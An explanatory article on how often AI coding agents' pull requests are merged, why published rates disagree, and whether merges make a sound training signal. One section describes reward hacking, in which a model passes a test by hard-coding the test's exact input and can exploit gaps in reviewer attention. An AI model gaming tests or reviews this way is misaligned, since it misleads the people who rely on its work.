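# Merge Rates of Pull Requests Written by AI Coding Agents, as Feedback and as a Training Signal

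## What is an agent-authored pull request, and why treat its merge as feedback?

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a code repository, which its author submits for others to review and accept or decline. Programmers submit many pull requests through GitHub, a site where they store and discuss code. Accepting a pull request means merging it, which makes the changes part of the project. The project's maintainers have the authority to merge, and they may be paid staff, volunteers or a single hobbyist.

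Since 2025, a growing share of pull requests has come from AI coding agents. These programs, built around large language models, take a task in ordinary language, read the repository, edit files and run tests. A pull request is agent-authored if an agent wrote all or most of its changes, regardless of whose account opened it.

Each merge decision leaves a yes-or-no record, the merge label, which companies that build agents can use as feedback on their agents' work. How good that feedback is depends on what happens between the task and the merge decision.

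### From task to decision

Suppose a small open-source program exports address books as CSV files, plain text in which commas separate the columns. A user files an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) saying that a contact saved as "Smith, Jane" comes out split across two columns. A maintainer hands the issue to an agent. If the agent is GitHub's own, Copilot, the maintainer assigns it the issue, much as they would assign one to a colleague. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, Cognition's Devin takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page, while developers start OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor from their editors, terminals or own programs.

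The agent then changes the code and saves its work in steps, called commits, usually on a branch, which is a parallel line of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task in the first version of Codex ran in an isolated copy of the repository and typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. The user could then ask for revisions, open a pull request, take the changes straight into their own files, or discard them. Only one of these choices produces a pull request, so users have already filtered out some of the agent's work before the public record begins.

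A pull request's page shows a description and discussion, the list of commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The author can open the pull request as a draft, which GitHub does not allow anyone to merge until the author marks it ready for review. Copilot's pull requests always start as drafts, according to Microsoft's training page *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. The question of whether to count drafts in the total is one reason published merge rates are hard to compare.

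The next step is continuous integration (CI), the automated builds, tests and style checks that a project runs on each proposed change. CI starts automatically for most contributors who belong to a project, but by default GitHub holds it back on Copilot's pull requests until a person has looked at the change and clicked a button. It does this because CI scripts may have access to passwords and other secrets. After some users complained about the delay, GitHub announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval, in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A Copilot pull request may therefore lack test results only because nobody had approved the CI run.

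Someone may then review the pull request, though this doesn't always happen. In the CSV case, a careful reviewer might ask what happens to a name that contains quotation marks as well as a comma. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), the paper on the main public dataset of agents' pull requests, reproduces a real exchange in which Copilot submitted a patch for an issue, a human reviewer commented, and Copilot answered with another commit and a reply. Since a change that GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot makes revisions only when someone with write access to the repository mentions it by name. Maintainers can also fix the branch themselves, in which case the code they merge is partly their own.

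A repository can make some of this compulsory. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, the common requirements are at least one approving review from another collaborator and a pass on all required checks, and the merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets them. A repository can now also let Copilot's automated reviewer, instead of a person, give an approval that counts towards the requirement, though this feature is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

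A pull request may be merged, closed without a merge, or left open. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) warns against reading a merge as human approval or a closure as human rejection. A bot may have merged the pull request, or a rule that clears out inactive branches may have closed it, and the records do not show whether a person or an automated process was responsible.

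### Whose account, and whose decision

Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts. Claude Code, Codex and, in most cases, Cursor open them from the account of the developer who started the agent. This difference affects who is visible in the data and who is likely to be judging whose work.

A pull request from a bot account is visibly an agent's, but one from a developer's own account looks like the developer's work unless the agent leaves a mark, such as a telltale prefix on the branch name. Claude Code's mark is a short text at the end of the pull request. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents by their habits, notes that the AIDev dataset has no other way to identify Claude Code. If a developer switches the text off, the dataset counts the agent's pull request as human-written. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains an index of agents' public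 output, lists 12 of 34 agents as leaving no public signal that its compilers can detect.

Even so, the pull requests that developers open from their own accounts dominate the visible total. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* gives weekly counts for late October 2026 of about 1.6 million public pull requests for Claude Code, 334,000 for Codex and 128,000 for Cursor, compared with 27,021 for Jules, 12,966 for Copilot and 8,709 for Devin. The three larger figures are estimates, which Amplifying warns can swing by 30 to 40 percent between measurements. But their sum is roughly forty times that of the other three, so an error of that size would not close the gap.

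The developers behind those accounts are often insiders. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, collected 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and checked each pull request author's relationship to the project. The author was an owner, member or collaborator for 43% of the comments on Claude Code's pull requests, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor. The share was 1% for Copilot and 7% for Devin, as one would expect when the author is a bot. These are shares of comments, so they exclude pull requests that received none, as would often happen when an insider merges their own agent's work.

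The person who gives a coding agent a task can often merge the resulting pull request too. GitHub has a partial safeguard for Copilot. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked for the pull request, so someone else must approve it. Where a repository requires no approvals, any developer with write access can write the instruction, glance at the diff and merge.

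The timing suggests that many merges happen in roughly this way. Russo examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is GitHub's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7% of all the pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. In a narrower comparison within the same repositories, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged in under two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

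A six-minute merge is not necessarily careless. By *AgenTag*'s count, about 65% of the pull requests in that collection came from Codex, and a Codex user could read the diff and the test logs before opening the pull request. Such a user may have finished reviewing the code by then, but the record doesn't show who did this and who read nothing. Amplifying sensibly concludes that its own merge rates, which include people merging their own work, measure "landed work, not independent review". The data are also old by the standards of this field, and habits may have changed since.

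### Reward, proxy, critic and reward hacking

To see what a developer of agents might do with merge labels, one needs a few ideas from machine learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For the CSV bug, the model might write twenty different fixes. The developer runs a set of tests on each, gives 1 to every fix that passes and 0 to the rest, and repeats this over many thousands of tasks. In principle, the developer could easily replace the tests with merge labels, giving 1 if a maintainer merged the change and 0 if not. OpenAI had a related goal when it trained codex-1, the model behind the first Codex. It used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences"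 and to run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how it had measured those preferences.

The developer wants the CSV fix to export every name properly, break nothing else, and be easy for the next programmer to follow. Nothing measures all of this directly, so the developer uses a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to go along with it. Passing tests and being merged are both proxies. Each can usually distinguish a good fix from a bad one, but either can fail. The tests may include a name with a comma but none with quotation marks, so a fix that mishandles quotation marks could pass. A maintainer may close a good fix because a colleague repaired the bug an hour earlier.

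A critic is a second model, trained to predict how good an agent's work is. It is useful because real verdicts come slowly and only once. No maintainer will review twenty versions of the same CSV fix, but a critic trained on past decisions can score all twenty in seconds, and the agent can then submit the highest-scoring version. The critic's scores can also serve as the reward in training. However, a critic predicts whatever its training data recorded, so one trained on merge labels estimates the chance that someone would merge the change. Any difference between that chance and the quality of the change will affect every agent trained on the critic's scores.

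Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the test for the CSV bug uses the name "Smith, Jane", a model can pass by adding a line that checks for that exact name and prints the right output, while every other name with a comma still breaks. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat. Among many attempts, some will happen to exploit a weakness in the test. Those attempts get the full reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If merges were the reward, the weakness would be whatever reviewers overlook, which is harder to inspect than a test file.

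### What makes merges attractive

Merges are still useful as a signal, partly because the alternatives have problems too. Someone has to write tests, and they cover only what that person thought of. Paying experienced engineers to grade patches is slow and expensive. Maintainers already make merge decisions as part of their work, so each decision costs the agent's developer nothing extra, and it concerns a task that somebody in a real project wanted done.

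The merge decision can also carry information that tests leave out. Farrag describes a documentation change that an agent made to a project called Phoenix. A reviewer remarked that people more commonly use a different function, which already existed in a file the agent had not touched. No test would have failed because of this. By Farrag's automated count, 6.5% of review comments on agents' pull requests name an existing part of the repository outside the change, and the count probably misses many. When a reviewer acts on this kind of knowledge about how a project does things, the merge decision reflects some of it, so a decision made without a reviewer lacks that information.

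Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total. In March, they started about a sixth as many, which was 17% of the total. These figures come from GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, as relayed in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). They imply that the monthly total grew to about two and a half times its size in six months, so agents were mostly adding pull requests, not replacing ones that people would have started. GitHub credited better models, better tools and more use of cloud computing, but didn't attribute the growth to any one of them. Over the twelve months to the end of September, people and bots merged 1.3 billion pull requests of all kinds.

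Public datasets capture only some of this activity because they exclude private repositories, which GitHub's totals generally include, and depend on the marks that agents leave. Amplifying found such marks on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled in late October, around half of GitHub's September share. Private repositories and unmarked agents most likely both contribute to the difference. EconoTimes notes that the Octoverse figures count activity and do not assess the quality or usefulness of the software.

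Still, even the visible part includes millions of decisions a month, more than any company could pay engineers to make. But the same label covers very different decisions. A maintainer who merges a stranger's change after two days of argument and a developer who merges their own agent's change after four minutes both produce a 1, so it is unclear exactly what a merge measures.

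## How often are agents' pull requests merged, and why do the figures disagree?

Published merge rates for Copilot's pull requests include 38.2% and 80.5%. Part of the difference is because the agents and their users have changed a good deal since the first counts in mid-2025. But two studies of the same dataset also reported different rates for Copilot, 43% and 68%, because they counted different pull requests.

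### How AIDev finds agents

Most academic figures come from AIDev, a dataset built with GitHub's ordinary search. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) list their query for each agent in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They identified Devin's pull requests by the bot account that opens them, and those from Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names that begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". For Copilot, they also checked the account name. For Claude Code, they searched for the phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude". They adapted most of these queries from PRarena, an existing public tracker.

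The queries limit what the dataset can contain. If a developer renames a Codex branch before opening the pull request, the search misses it.

The first release of AIDev covered 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. The second, which Li and colleagues cut off on 1 August, has 932,791 from 116,211 repositories, so the total doubled in about six weeks. The dataset has not grown since. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the repositories in AIDev, says the dataset's coverage ends on 30 July 2025 and notes that the latest update to the public copy, in May 2026, changed only the metadata.

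AIDev covers agents in their first months. The data end less than eleven weeks after Codex became available, and OpenAI has since replaced the model behind it several times. The rates are still useful for understanding how merge rates behave, but they don't measure how current products perform.

Most studies use the curated subset that Russo examined, 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only this part includes the comments, reviews and code changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) gives its merge counts by agent. Projects merged 24,014 of the 33,596, or 71.5%. Many papers quote this rate for "agents", but it mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 21,799 of the pull requests and had 82.6% of them merged. The rate for the other four agents together is 50.9%.

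### Trackers that are still running

Amplifying, whose index of public agent output supplied the weekly counts in the previous section, also publishes merge rates. It uses pull requests from an eight-week window that ends about ten days before the count, so that recent ones have had time to merge. Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) reports that 58,822 of Devin's 83,590 pull requests from 24 August to 18 October 2026 were merged, or 70.4%. These counts are exact because Devin works through its own bot account.

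Two other Amplifying pages cover more agents and show how much merge rates can change in a few months. *Autonomy and trust* (2026), a snapshot from June, lists Copilot at 80.5% and Devin at 61.3%. By the autumn, the *Coding Agents Index* (2026) listed Copilot at 68.1% and Devin at 69.6%. The latest edition, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), has data to 1 December and lists Claude Code at 91.1%, Codex at 84.7% and Copilot at 67.6%.

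That December edition also reports that Copilot opened 170 pull requests in the latest week and Google's Jules opened 9, when both had been opening thousands a week in the autumn. Two agents from different companies losing about 99% of their volume in the same month looks much more like a broken search than a real decline. Amplifying nevertheless treats Copilot's decline as real, because it counts that agent's bot account exactly.

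LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild* tracks every public pull request on GitHub since 15 May 2025, including those by people, and divides the number merged by the number closed. By this measure, the merge rate is 80.3% for people, 93.4% for Codex, 87.3% for Claude Code, 83.7% for Cursor, 77.4% for Copilot and 74.1% for Devin.

LogicStar's copy of these figures is undated, but it is probably about as old as the counts that the programmer Simon Willison got from GitHub searches in October 2025, because its Codex total of 2.08 million pull requests is close to his 1.9 million. The Claude Code totals are much further apart. LogicStar has 17,009 pull requests, while Willison found 146,000 by searching for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", probably because LogicStar's rules recognise far fewer of them. LogicStar's merge rate for Claude Code is 78.0% of all opened pull requests and Willison's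 is 84.2%, a modest gap for two samples so different in size.

### Rates by agent and by task

The table below also draws on *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which filtered AIDev's curated subset down to 7,156 pull requests. It kept only closed pull requests from projects with either of two permissive licences, and only those with at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator.

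| Merge rate (%) | Li and colleagues | Ehsani and colleagues | Pinna and colleagues | Amplifying | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from | to 22 June 2025 | to 30 July 2025 | to 30 July 2025 | June 2026 | autumn 2026 |
| Projects | 500+ stars | 100+ stars | 100+ stars, two licences | all public | all public |
| Divided by | all opened | all opened | closed, with outside comment | all opened, after a wait | all opened, after a wait |
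| Codex | 65.3 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 59.0 | 71.9 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 66.4 | 74.2 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 69.6 |
| Copilot | 38.2 | 43.0 | 68.0 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| Human authors | 76.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Documentation | – | 84 | 82.1 | – | – |
| New features | – | – | 66.1 | – | – |
| Bug fixes | – | 64 | 66.0 | – | – |
| Performance | – | 55 | 55.4 | – | – |

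Claude Code's merge rate was 59.0% in mid-2025 and above 90% in 2026. Better models may well have contributed to the increase, but the samples also differ. The first figure covers 459 pull requests in fairly popular projects, while the second covers millions across all of public GitHub, where many people merge their own agent's work. The data in the table isn't enough to separate the effect of better models from the effect of the different samples.

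Pinna and colleagues measured change over time more consistently because they used the same counting rule throughout. Devin's merge rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%, while the other agents' rates stayed roughly level. Devin's work shifted towards new features over the same period, which makes the rise more impressive because projects merge features less often than documentation. But the weekly figures were noisy, and a straight line accounts for only about a third of their variation. The study doesn't show whether Devin improved or its users learned what to ask of it.

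The ranking of task types by merge rate differs much less between the two samples than the ranking of agents does. In both samples, documentation is merged much more often than bug fixes, and performance work (making software run faster) ranks near the bottom. Documentation may be easier for a language model to write, and reviewers may also be less strict about it because a clumsy sentence rarely breaks anything.

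Pinna and colleagues seem to overstate the effect of task type when they call it a dominant factor, with 29 points between the merge rates of the best and worst common tasks. In their own data, projects merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's, a difference of 37 points within a single task. In the unfiltered subset, projects merged 81% of Codex's new features and 38% of Copilot's, an even wider gap. Only six of the 64 comparisons between pairs of agents were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of those were in bug fixes. Agents seem to differ a lot on bug fixes and very little on documentation.

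Merge rates also depend on what a company builds its agent to propose. In Amplifying's autumn figures, Vercel's agent has the lowest rate, at 33.1%. Vercel is a web-hosting company, and 498 of 500 sampled pull requests from its agent had titles about installing Vercel's own analytics and speed-measurement tools. Many projects wouldn't want those pull requests even if they were flawless.

### Merged out of what?

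*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) classifies the 33,596 pull requests by their timestamps. A pull request with a merge time counts as merged, one with only a closing time as closed, and one with neither as open. By this rule, 71.5% were merged, 21.6% closed and 6.9% open when data collection ended. The merge rate is then either 71.5% of all the pull requests or 71.5 / (71.5 + 21.6) = 76.8% of those that were merged or closed.

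The difference is only five points because Codex dominates the total and leaves few pull requests open. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted the outcomes of bug fixes for each agent. Projects had merged 845 of Copilot's 1,993 pull requests, closed 713 and left 435 open. Copilot's merge rate was therefore 42.4% of all its pull requests, or 54.2% of those decided.

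Devin had only 38 of its 1,249 fixes still open, so excluding open fixes raises its merge rate only slightly, from 42.9% to 44.3%. Copilot is therefore half a point behind Devin when open fixes are counted and ten points ahead when they are excluded. Claude Code's rate rises even more than Copilot's, from 57.4% to 72.5%, but it had only 115 fixes.

The final merge rates depend on what happens to the open pull requests. Copilot's would be 42.4% if projects merged none of its 435 open pull requests and 64.2% if they merged all of them. Devin's would be between 42.9% and 46.0%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from that snapshot which agent's fixes did better.

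LogicStar argues that merge rates should leave out open pull requests, because these are either under review or forgotten and so show neither success nor failure. In its own figures, Cursor had 204,823 pull requests opened and 134,423 closed, including 112,562 that were merged. Its merge rate is 83.7% of closed pull requests but 55.0% of opened ones, because about a third were still open. Cursor ranks above Copilot and Devin when open pull requests are left out, but below both, and last among the agents in the table above, when they are counted.

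LogicStar's argument for leaving out open pull requests makes some sense when a pull request is a day old, but less when it has sat untouched for two months. In the first AIDev release, the median time to merge for merged pull requests was 0.3 hours for Codex and 17.2 hours for Copilot, the slowest of the five agents, so a pull request that has been open for weeks probably won't be merged. Leaving it out generously assumes that it would merge as often as the decided ones, though it would be too harsh to count it as a failure on the day it opens. Amplifying's rule of waiting ten days and then dividing by all pull requests, including open ones, is a sensible compromise, although ten days is still short for a slow-moving volunteer project.

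The filter that Pinna and colleagues used has an even bigger effect, and it explains the difference between the two Copilot figures at the start of this section. Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's merge rate. Requiring an outside review or comment probably raises it further, by removing pull requests that were closed without discussion. The same requirement lowers Codex's rate, because it removes many pull requests that were merged within minutes without a review or comment from anyone else. Copilot's rate rises from 43.0% to 68.0% and Codex's falls from 82.6% to 77.9%, which narrows the gap between them from about 40 points to about 10.

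### Drafts and discarded attempts

Copilot has many open pull requests largely because it opens each one as a draft before doing the work. Li and colleagues found that the median time from the opening of a Copilot pull request to the agent finishing its work was 12.8 minutes. A Copilot pull request therefore counts towards the total even if the attempt fails.

Codex opens a pull request only after its user has approved the result. LogicStar cites this difference between agents as a reason to be very cautious about using merge rates to measure an agent's quality.

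Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and get 60 right. The first opens a pull request for every task, and the project merges the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 60%. The second agent's users check the results first, discard 30 of the 40 failures, and open pull requests for the remaining 70 attempts. The project again merges the 60 good ones, but the merge rate is now 86%. The 30 discarded attempts don't appear in the public record.

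A fairer comparison would divide by the number of pull requests that somebody had marked ready for review, but none of the rates above do this. The timestamps that Nachuma and Zibran used don't distinguish drafts from other pull requests, so an abandoned draft counts as open. Counting only ready pull requests would still leave part of the gap, because marking a draft as ready is a smaller step than deciding to publish the work.

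### Popular projects merge less

Researchers set a minimum number of GitHub stars to exclude toy projects and homework, and the merge rate depends heavily on the minimum they choose. In the first AIDev release, projects with at least 500 stars merged 65.3% of Codex's pull requests. In the second release, which lowered the minimum to 100 stars, the figure was 82.6%. Across all of public GitHub, LogicStar's counts show that 86.6% of the Codex pull requests opened were merged.

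Those three figures come from slightly different periods, so some of the rise could be due to time. But a comparison between closer dates still shows a lower merge rate in projects with more stars. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also starts from AIDev but keeps only decided pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Those projects merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61.3%, compared with 76.8% when the minimum was 100 stars. If both counts use the same release of AIDev, projects with between 100 and 500 stars must have merged about 85% of their decided pull requests.

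LogicStar finds that agents' merge rates drop significantly as projects get more popular, while people's rates stay more stable. A likely reason is that a project with four stars often has a single developer, who both starts the agent and decides whether to merge its changes. In a project with 5,000 stars, that decision is more likely to be made by a maintainer who didn't ask for the change. The number of stars is only an indirect measure of who decides, but most datasets have nothing closer.

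The thresholds also leave out most of the activity, since the curated subset is only 3.6% of the second AIDev release. Academic papers mostly describe this small, relatively demanding part of GitHub, while the trackers mostly describe the rest, so the trackers' higher rates are unsurprising.

### Comparisons with human authors

In the first AIDev release, Li and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with about 6,600 that people had opened in the same group of popular projects. Projects merged 76.8% of the human pull requests, a higher share than for any of the five agents. The gap was widest for new features, bug fixes and performance work. Documentation was the exception, with 88.6% of Codex's pull requests and 85.7% of Claude Code's merged, against 76.5% of people's. The Claude Code figure works out at 12 merged out of 14, which is too small a sample to be reliable.

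In LogicStar's site-wide figures, by contrast, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all have higher merge rates than people do. Both results can be correct, since the earlier one comes from projects with over 500 stars, while LogicStar's figures include every personal repository on GitHub.

In AIDev's later curated subset, the agan agent's pull requests can come from projects with as few as 100 stars, but the human ones come from projects with at least 500. The pilot for *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), a study of changes meant to speed software up, had 340 agent pull requests from the first group, where merging is easier, and only 88 human ones from the second, so the researchers built a new dataset instead. Comparing the 71.5% for agents with the 76.8% for people would make agents look nearly as acceptable as people, when the figures partly reflect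 the difference in projects.

The obvious remedy is to compare an agent's pull requests with human ones sent to the same repository, but suitable matches are hard to find. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of how agents' pull requests get tested, sampled 3,760 of them and found no eligible human pull request in the same repository for 2,194. A matched comparison would therefore leave out more than half of the sample, and the projects most likely to be excluded are those where agents do all the work.

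*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) made an even stricter comparison, matching Claude Code's pull requests with human-written ones by the same developer in the same project. This also controls for differences in developers' skill and standing. Finding enough human-written pull requests meant including older ones, and 176 of the 743 agent pull requests still had no match and were dropped. Projects accepted the agent's pull requests less often than the same developers' own.

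### Agents that look like people

All of these comparisons assume that people wrote the pull requests counted as human. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) tested that assumption for infrastructure as code, which means files that describe servers, networks and access rules so that a tool such as Terraform can set them up. The study covers 349,156 pull requests that change such files, opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 repositories.

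The study sorts pull requests in three steps. First, much as AIDev does, it classes a pull request as coming from a disclosed agent if an agent's account opened it or if its title, description or other details carry an agent's mark. Second, it uses 14 rules to search every commit in the remaining pull requests for traces of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, a "Generated with" footer, or an agent's email address. One matching commit is enough to class the pull request as coming from an undisclosed agent, which the study calls "silent". Third, it separates out ordinary automation bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies, and counts the rest as human.

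A pull request can be "undisclosed" without anyone hiding anything. A developer might let Claude Code write the commits, each with its usual co-author line, and then write the pull request's description by hand. The method also miscounts a pull request as an agent's when only one of its several commits is by an agent, and as human when an agent wrote it but the developer had switched off the co-author line.

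Undisclosed agents wrote 27,842 pull requests, 2.6 times as many as disclosed agents (10,779). The next table gives the merge rates and their differences, in percentage points, from the rate for people's pull requests.

| Group | Merge rate | Difference from people, overall | Adjusted for size, tool and month | Within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | – | – | – |
| Undisclosed agents | 87.4% | +8.5 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
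| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −2.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| Automation bots | 51.8% | −27.1 | −26.2 | −29.9 |

Overall, undisclosed agents' pull requests are merged more often than people's by 8.5 points, but within the same repository they are merged less often by 4.0 points. To get from the first figure to the second, Barrak and colleagues fitted a regression that uses a pull request's group, size, infrastructure tool and month to predict whether it is merged. In the last column, they added a separate term for each repository. This accounts for how lenient or strict each project is with everybody, so the remaining difference comes only from projects where both groups appear.

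The sign of the difference flips because developers mostly use undisclosed agents in projects with high merge rates, which raises the agents' overall rate. People's own merge rate was 86.2% in repositories that had pull requests from undisclosed agents and 75.6% elsewhere.

Disclosed agents trail people on every measure, by 10.4 points within the same repository. The gap did not change when Barrak and colleagues compared changes of the same type, so it does not seem to come from agents getting harder jobs, although disclosed agents do create new infrastructure more often than people do (34.0% of their pull requests against 21.4%). This comparison used a cleaned-up sample with a cap on very active repositories, in which disclosed agents trailed by 8.4 points and undisclosed ones by 2.1. Undisclosed agents trailed mainly on a few kinds of change, including software version upgrades (−11.6 points),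 and were about level with people in creating, extending or modifying infrastructure.

Some products have both disclosed and undisclosed pull requests, so their merge rates can be compared. When a developer pushed Copilot's commits and opened the pull request, projects merged 86.6%, compared with 70.3% when Copilot opened it. Devin's rates were 65.9% and 42.8%, although the first rests on just 88 cases. Claude's rates were nearly the same, at 88.3% undisclosed and 89.8% disclosed. Disclosed Claude pull requests also usually come from a developer's account, which suggests that the merge rate depends on whether a person vouched for the change and opened the pull request. Prejudice against visible agents could also play a part, but it would probably have lowered Claude's disclosed rate too. These figures don't prove that a person's involvement raises the merge rate, because developers may choose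 to put their own names on the better changes.

Projects merge barely half of the pull requests from the automation bots in the table, mostly because a newer update replaces an older one before anyone acts on it. If a researcher removed only the disclosed agents and counted everything else as human, the "human" merge rate in this data would be about 71%, eight points too low, and disclosed agents, at 76.3%, would seem to have a higher merge rate than people.

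### A ranking that changes after adjustment

Repositories can distort a comparison between agents in the same way. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a study from July, looked at closed pull requests in Python projects with more than 100 stars, up to November 2025. They then estimated each agent's chance of a merge with the following model:

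log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + agent + period + repository

Here p is the probability that a pull request merges. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. The period is one of four equal stretches of the project's time with agents. The repository term works much as it does in the infrastructure study, except that the model treats the repositories as draws from a bell curve around an average project. To get an agent's adjusted rate, the researchers set the repository term to that average.

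| Agent | Merged out of closed, unadjusted | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

The unadjusted column covers only projects with at least two pull requests from the agent, because the model needs a span of time to divide into periods. Codex is well ahead in that column, but after adjustment it drops to second and Copilot falls behind Cursor. An unadjusted rate weights every pull request equally, so a few projects that merge hundreds of Codex changes can largely determine its rate. Codex had 5,954 pull requests in 171 repositories, an average of 35 per repository, and Claude Code had 191 in 22. The model attributes much of an agent's success in a very accepting project to the project, and estimates how the agent would do in an average one.

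Mazloomzadeh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that Claude Code performs better. Their test doesn't support ranking it above Codex, because its estimated odds of a merge were 1.9 times as high but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Claude Code's lead over Cursor, Copilot and Devin was significant, but even those comparisons don't control for whether the person who started the agent also made the decision to merge.

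## Why are pull requests rejected, and how often do people repair them first?

Every rejected pull request gets the same merge label, 0, whether the code was wrong or a bot closed it before anyone read it. A merged pull request is labeled 1 even if a maintainer rewrote half of it first. Finding out how common such cases are requires reading the pull requests, and several groups of researchers have now done this for a few hundred at a time.

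### A close reading of 717 decisions

The fullest attempt to explain rejections is Peralta and colleagues' *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, which also examines merges. They started with the 11,048 decided pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and removed 1,249 that they describe as having no human comments. From the remaining 9,799, which they call human-reviewed, they sampled 353 rejections and 364 merges. Two annotators separately read each pull request, including its comments, test results and commits. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90 for the rejections and 1.0 for the merges, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

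The annotators sorted the rejections into three groups:

- 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work.
- 110 (31.2%) had a workflow reason. The pull request duplicated another, a newer one replaced it, nobody touched it for a long time, somebody had only been trying out the agent, or it went to the wrong place.
- 117 (33.1%) left no visible reason.

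Only a little over a third of rejections come with evidence that the agent failed, so a rejection alone doesn't prove failure. Some of the unexplained rejections were surely failures too, but the record doesn't show which.

The "human-reviewed" sample seems to include pull requests without any human comment. If the researchers had removed all of these, Codex should have lost many merged pull requests, since so many of its merges happen within minutes. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted merged pull requests in the same slice of AIDev without this filter, and its totals for Codex (2,834) and Devin (1,813) match those that Peralta and colleagues report after filtering. Of the 595 merged pull requests that the filter removed, 589 were Copilot's. The filter most likely removed pull requests where only bots had commented and kept those with no comments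 at all, which would also explain how a third of the "human-reviewed" rejections could show no reason.

### Devin and Codex

The three groups matter most when someone uses rejection rates to compare agents. The counts below for Devin and Codex come from the same study.

| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Decided pull requests | 3,380 | 3,989 |
| Rejected | 1,567 (46.4%) | 1,155 (29.0%) |
| Rejections that annotators read | 153 | 113 |
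| Clear agent failure | 37 (24.2%) | 54 (47.8%) |
| Workflow reason | 69 (45.1%) | 19 (16.8%) |
| No visible reason | 47 (30.7%) | 40 (35.4%) |

Projects rejected Devin's pull requests far more often, by about 17 points. But to estimate how often each agent clearly failed, we need to multiply its rejection rate by the share of its rejections that were clear failures:

Devin: (1,567 / 3,380) × (37 / 153) = 11.2%

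Codex: (1,155 / 3,989) × (54 / 113) = 13.8%

By this measure Codex does slightly worse. If we assume that every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the rates are nearly equal, at 25.5% for Devin and 24.1% for Codex. If we instead assume that the unexplained rejections split between failures and workflow reasons in the same proportion as the explained ones, the rates are 16.2% for Devin and 21.4% for Codex.

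Duplicate or abandoned pull requests arguably don't test the agent fairly, so they should also be left out of the denominator. Excluding all workflow rejections gives clear-failure rates of 14.2% for Devin and 14.5% for Codex. If unexplained rejections also count as failures, Devin's rate is again higher, at 32.2% against 25.3% for Codex, but the gap is 7 points instead of 17. The order of the two agents depends on choices that the data can't settle, so the 17-point gap can't be read as a difference in ability.

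The sample is also too small to support a new ranking. Sampling error alone gives each clear-failure rate a margin of about plus or minus 3 points, which is larger than the difference between the rates. The researchers sampled the agents roughly in proportion to their share of the rejections, so the sample includes only 8 rejected pull requests from Claude Code and 22 from Cursor, and the same calculation would be nearly useless for those two. All the projects were popular, and the pull requests date from mid-2025 or earlier.

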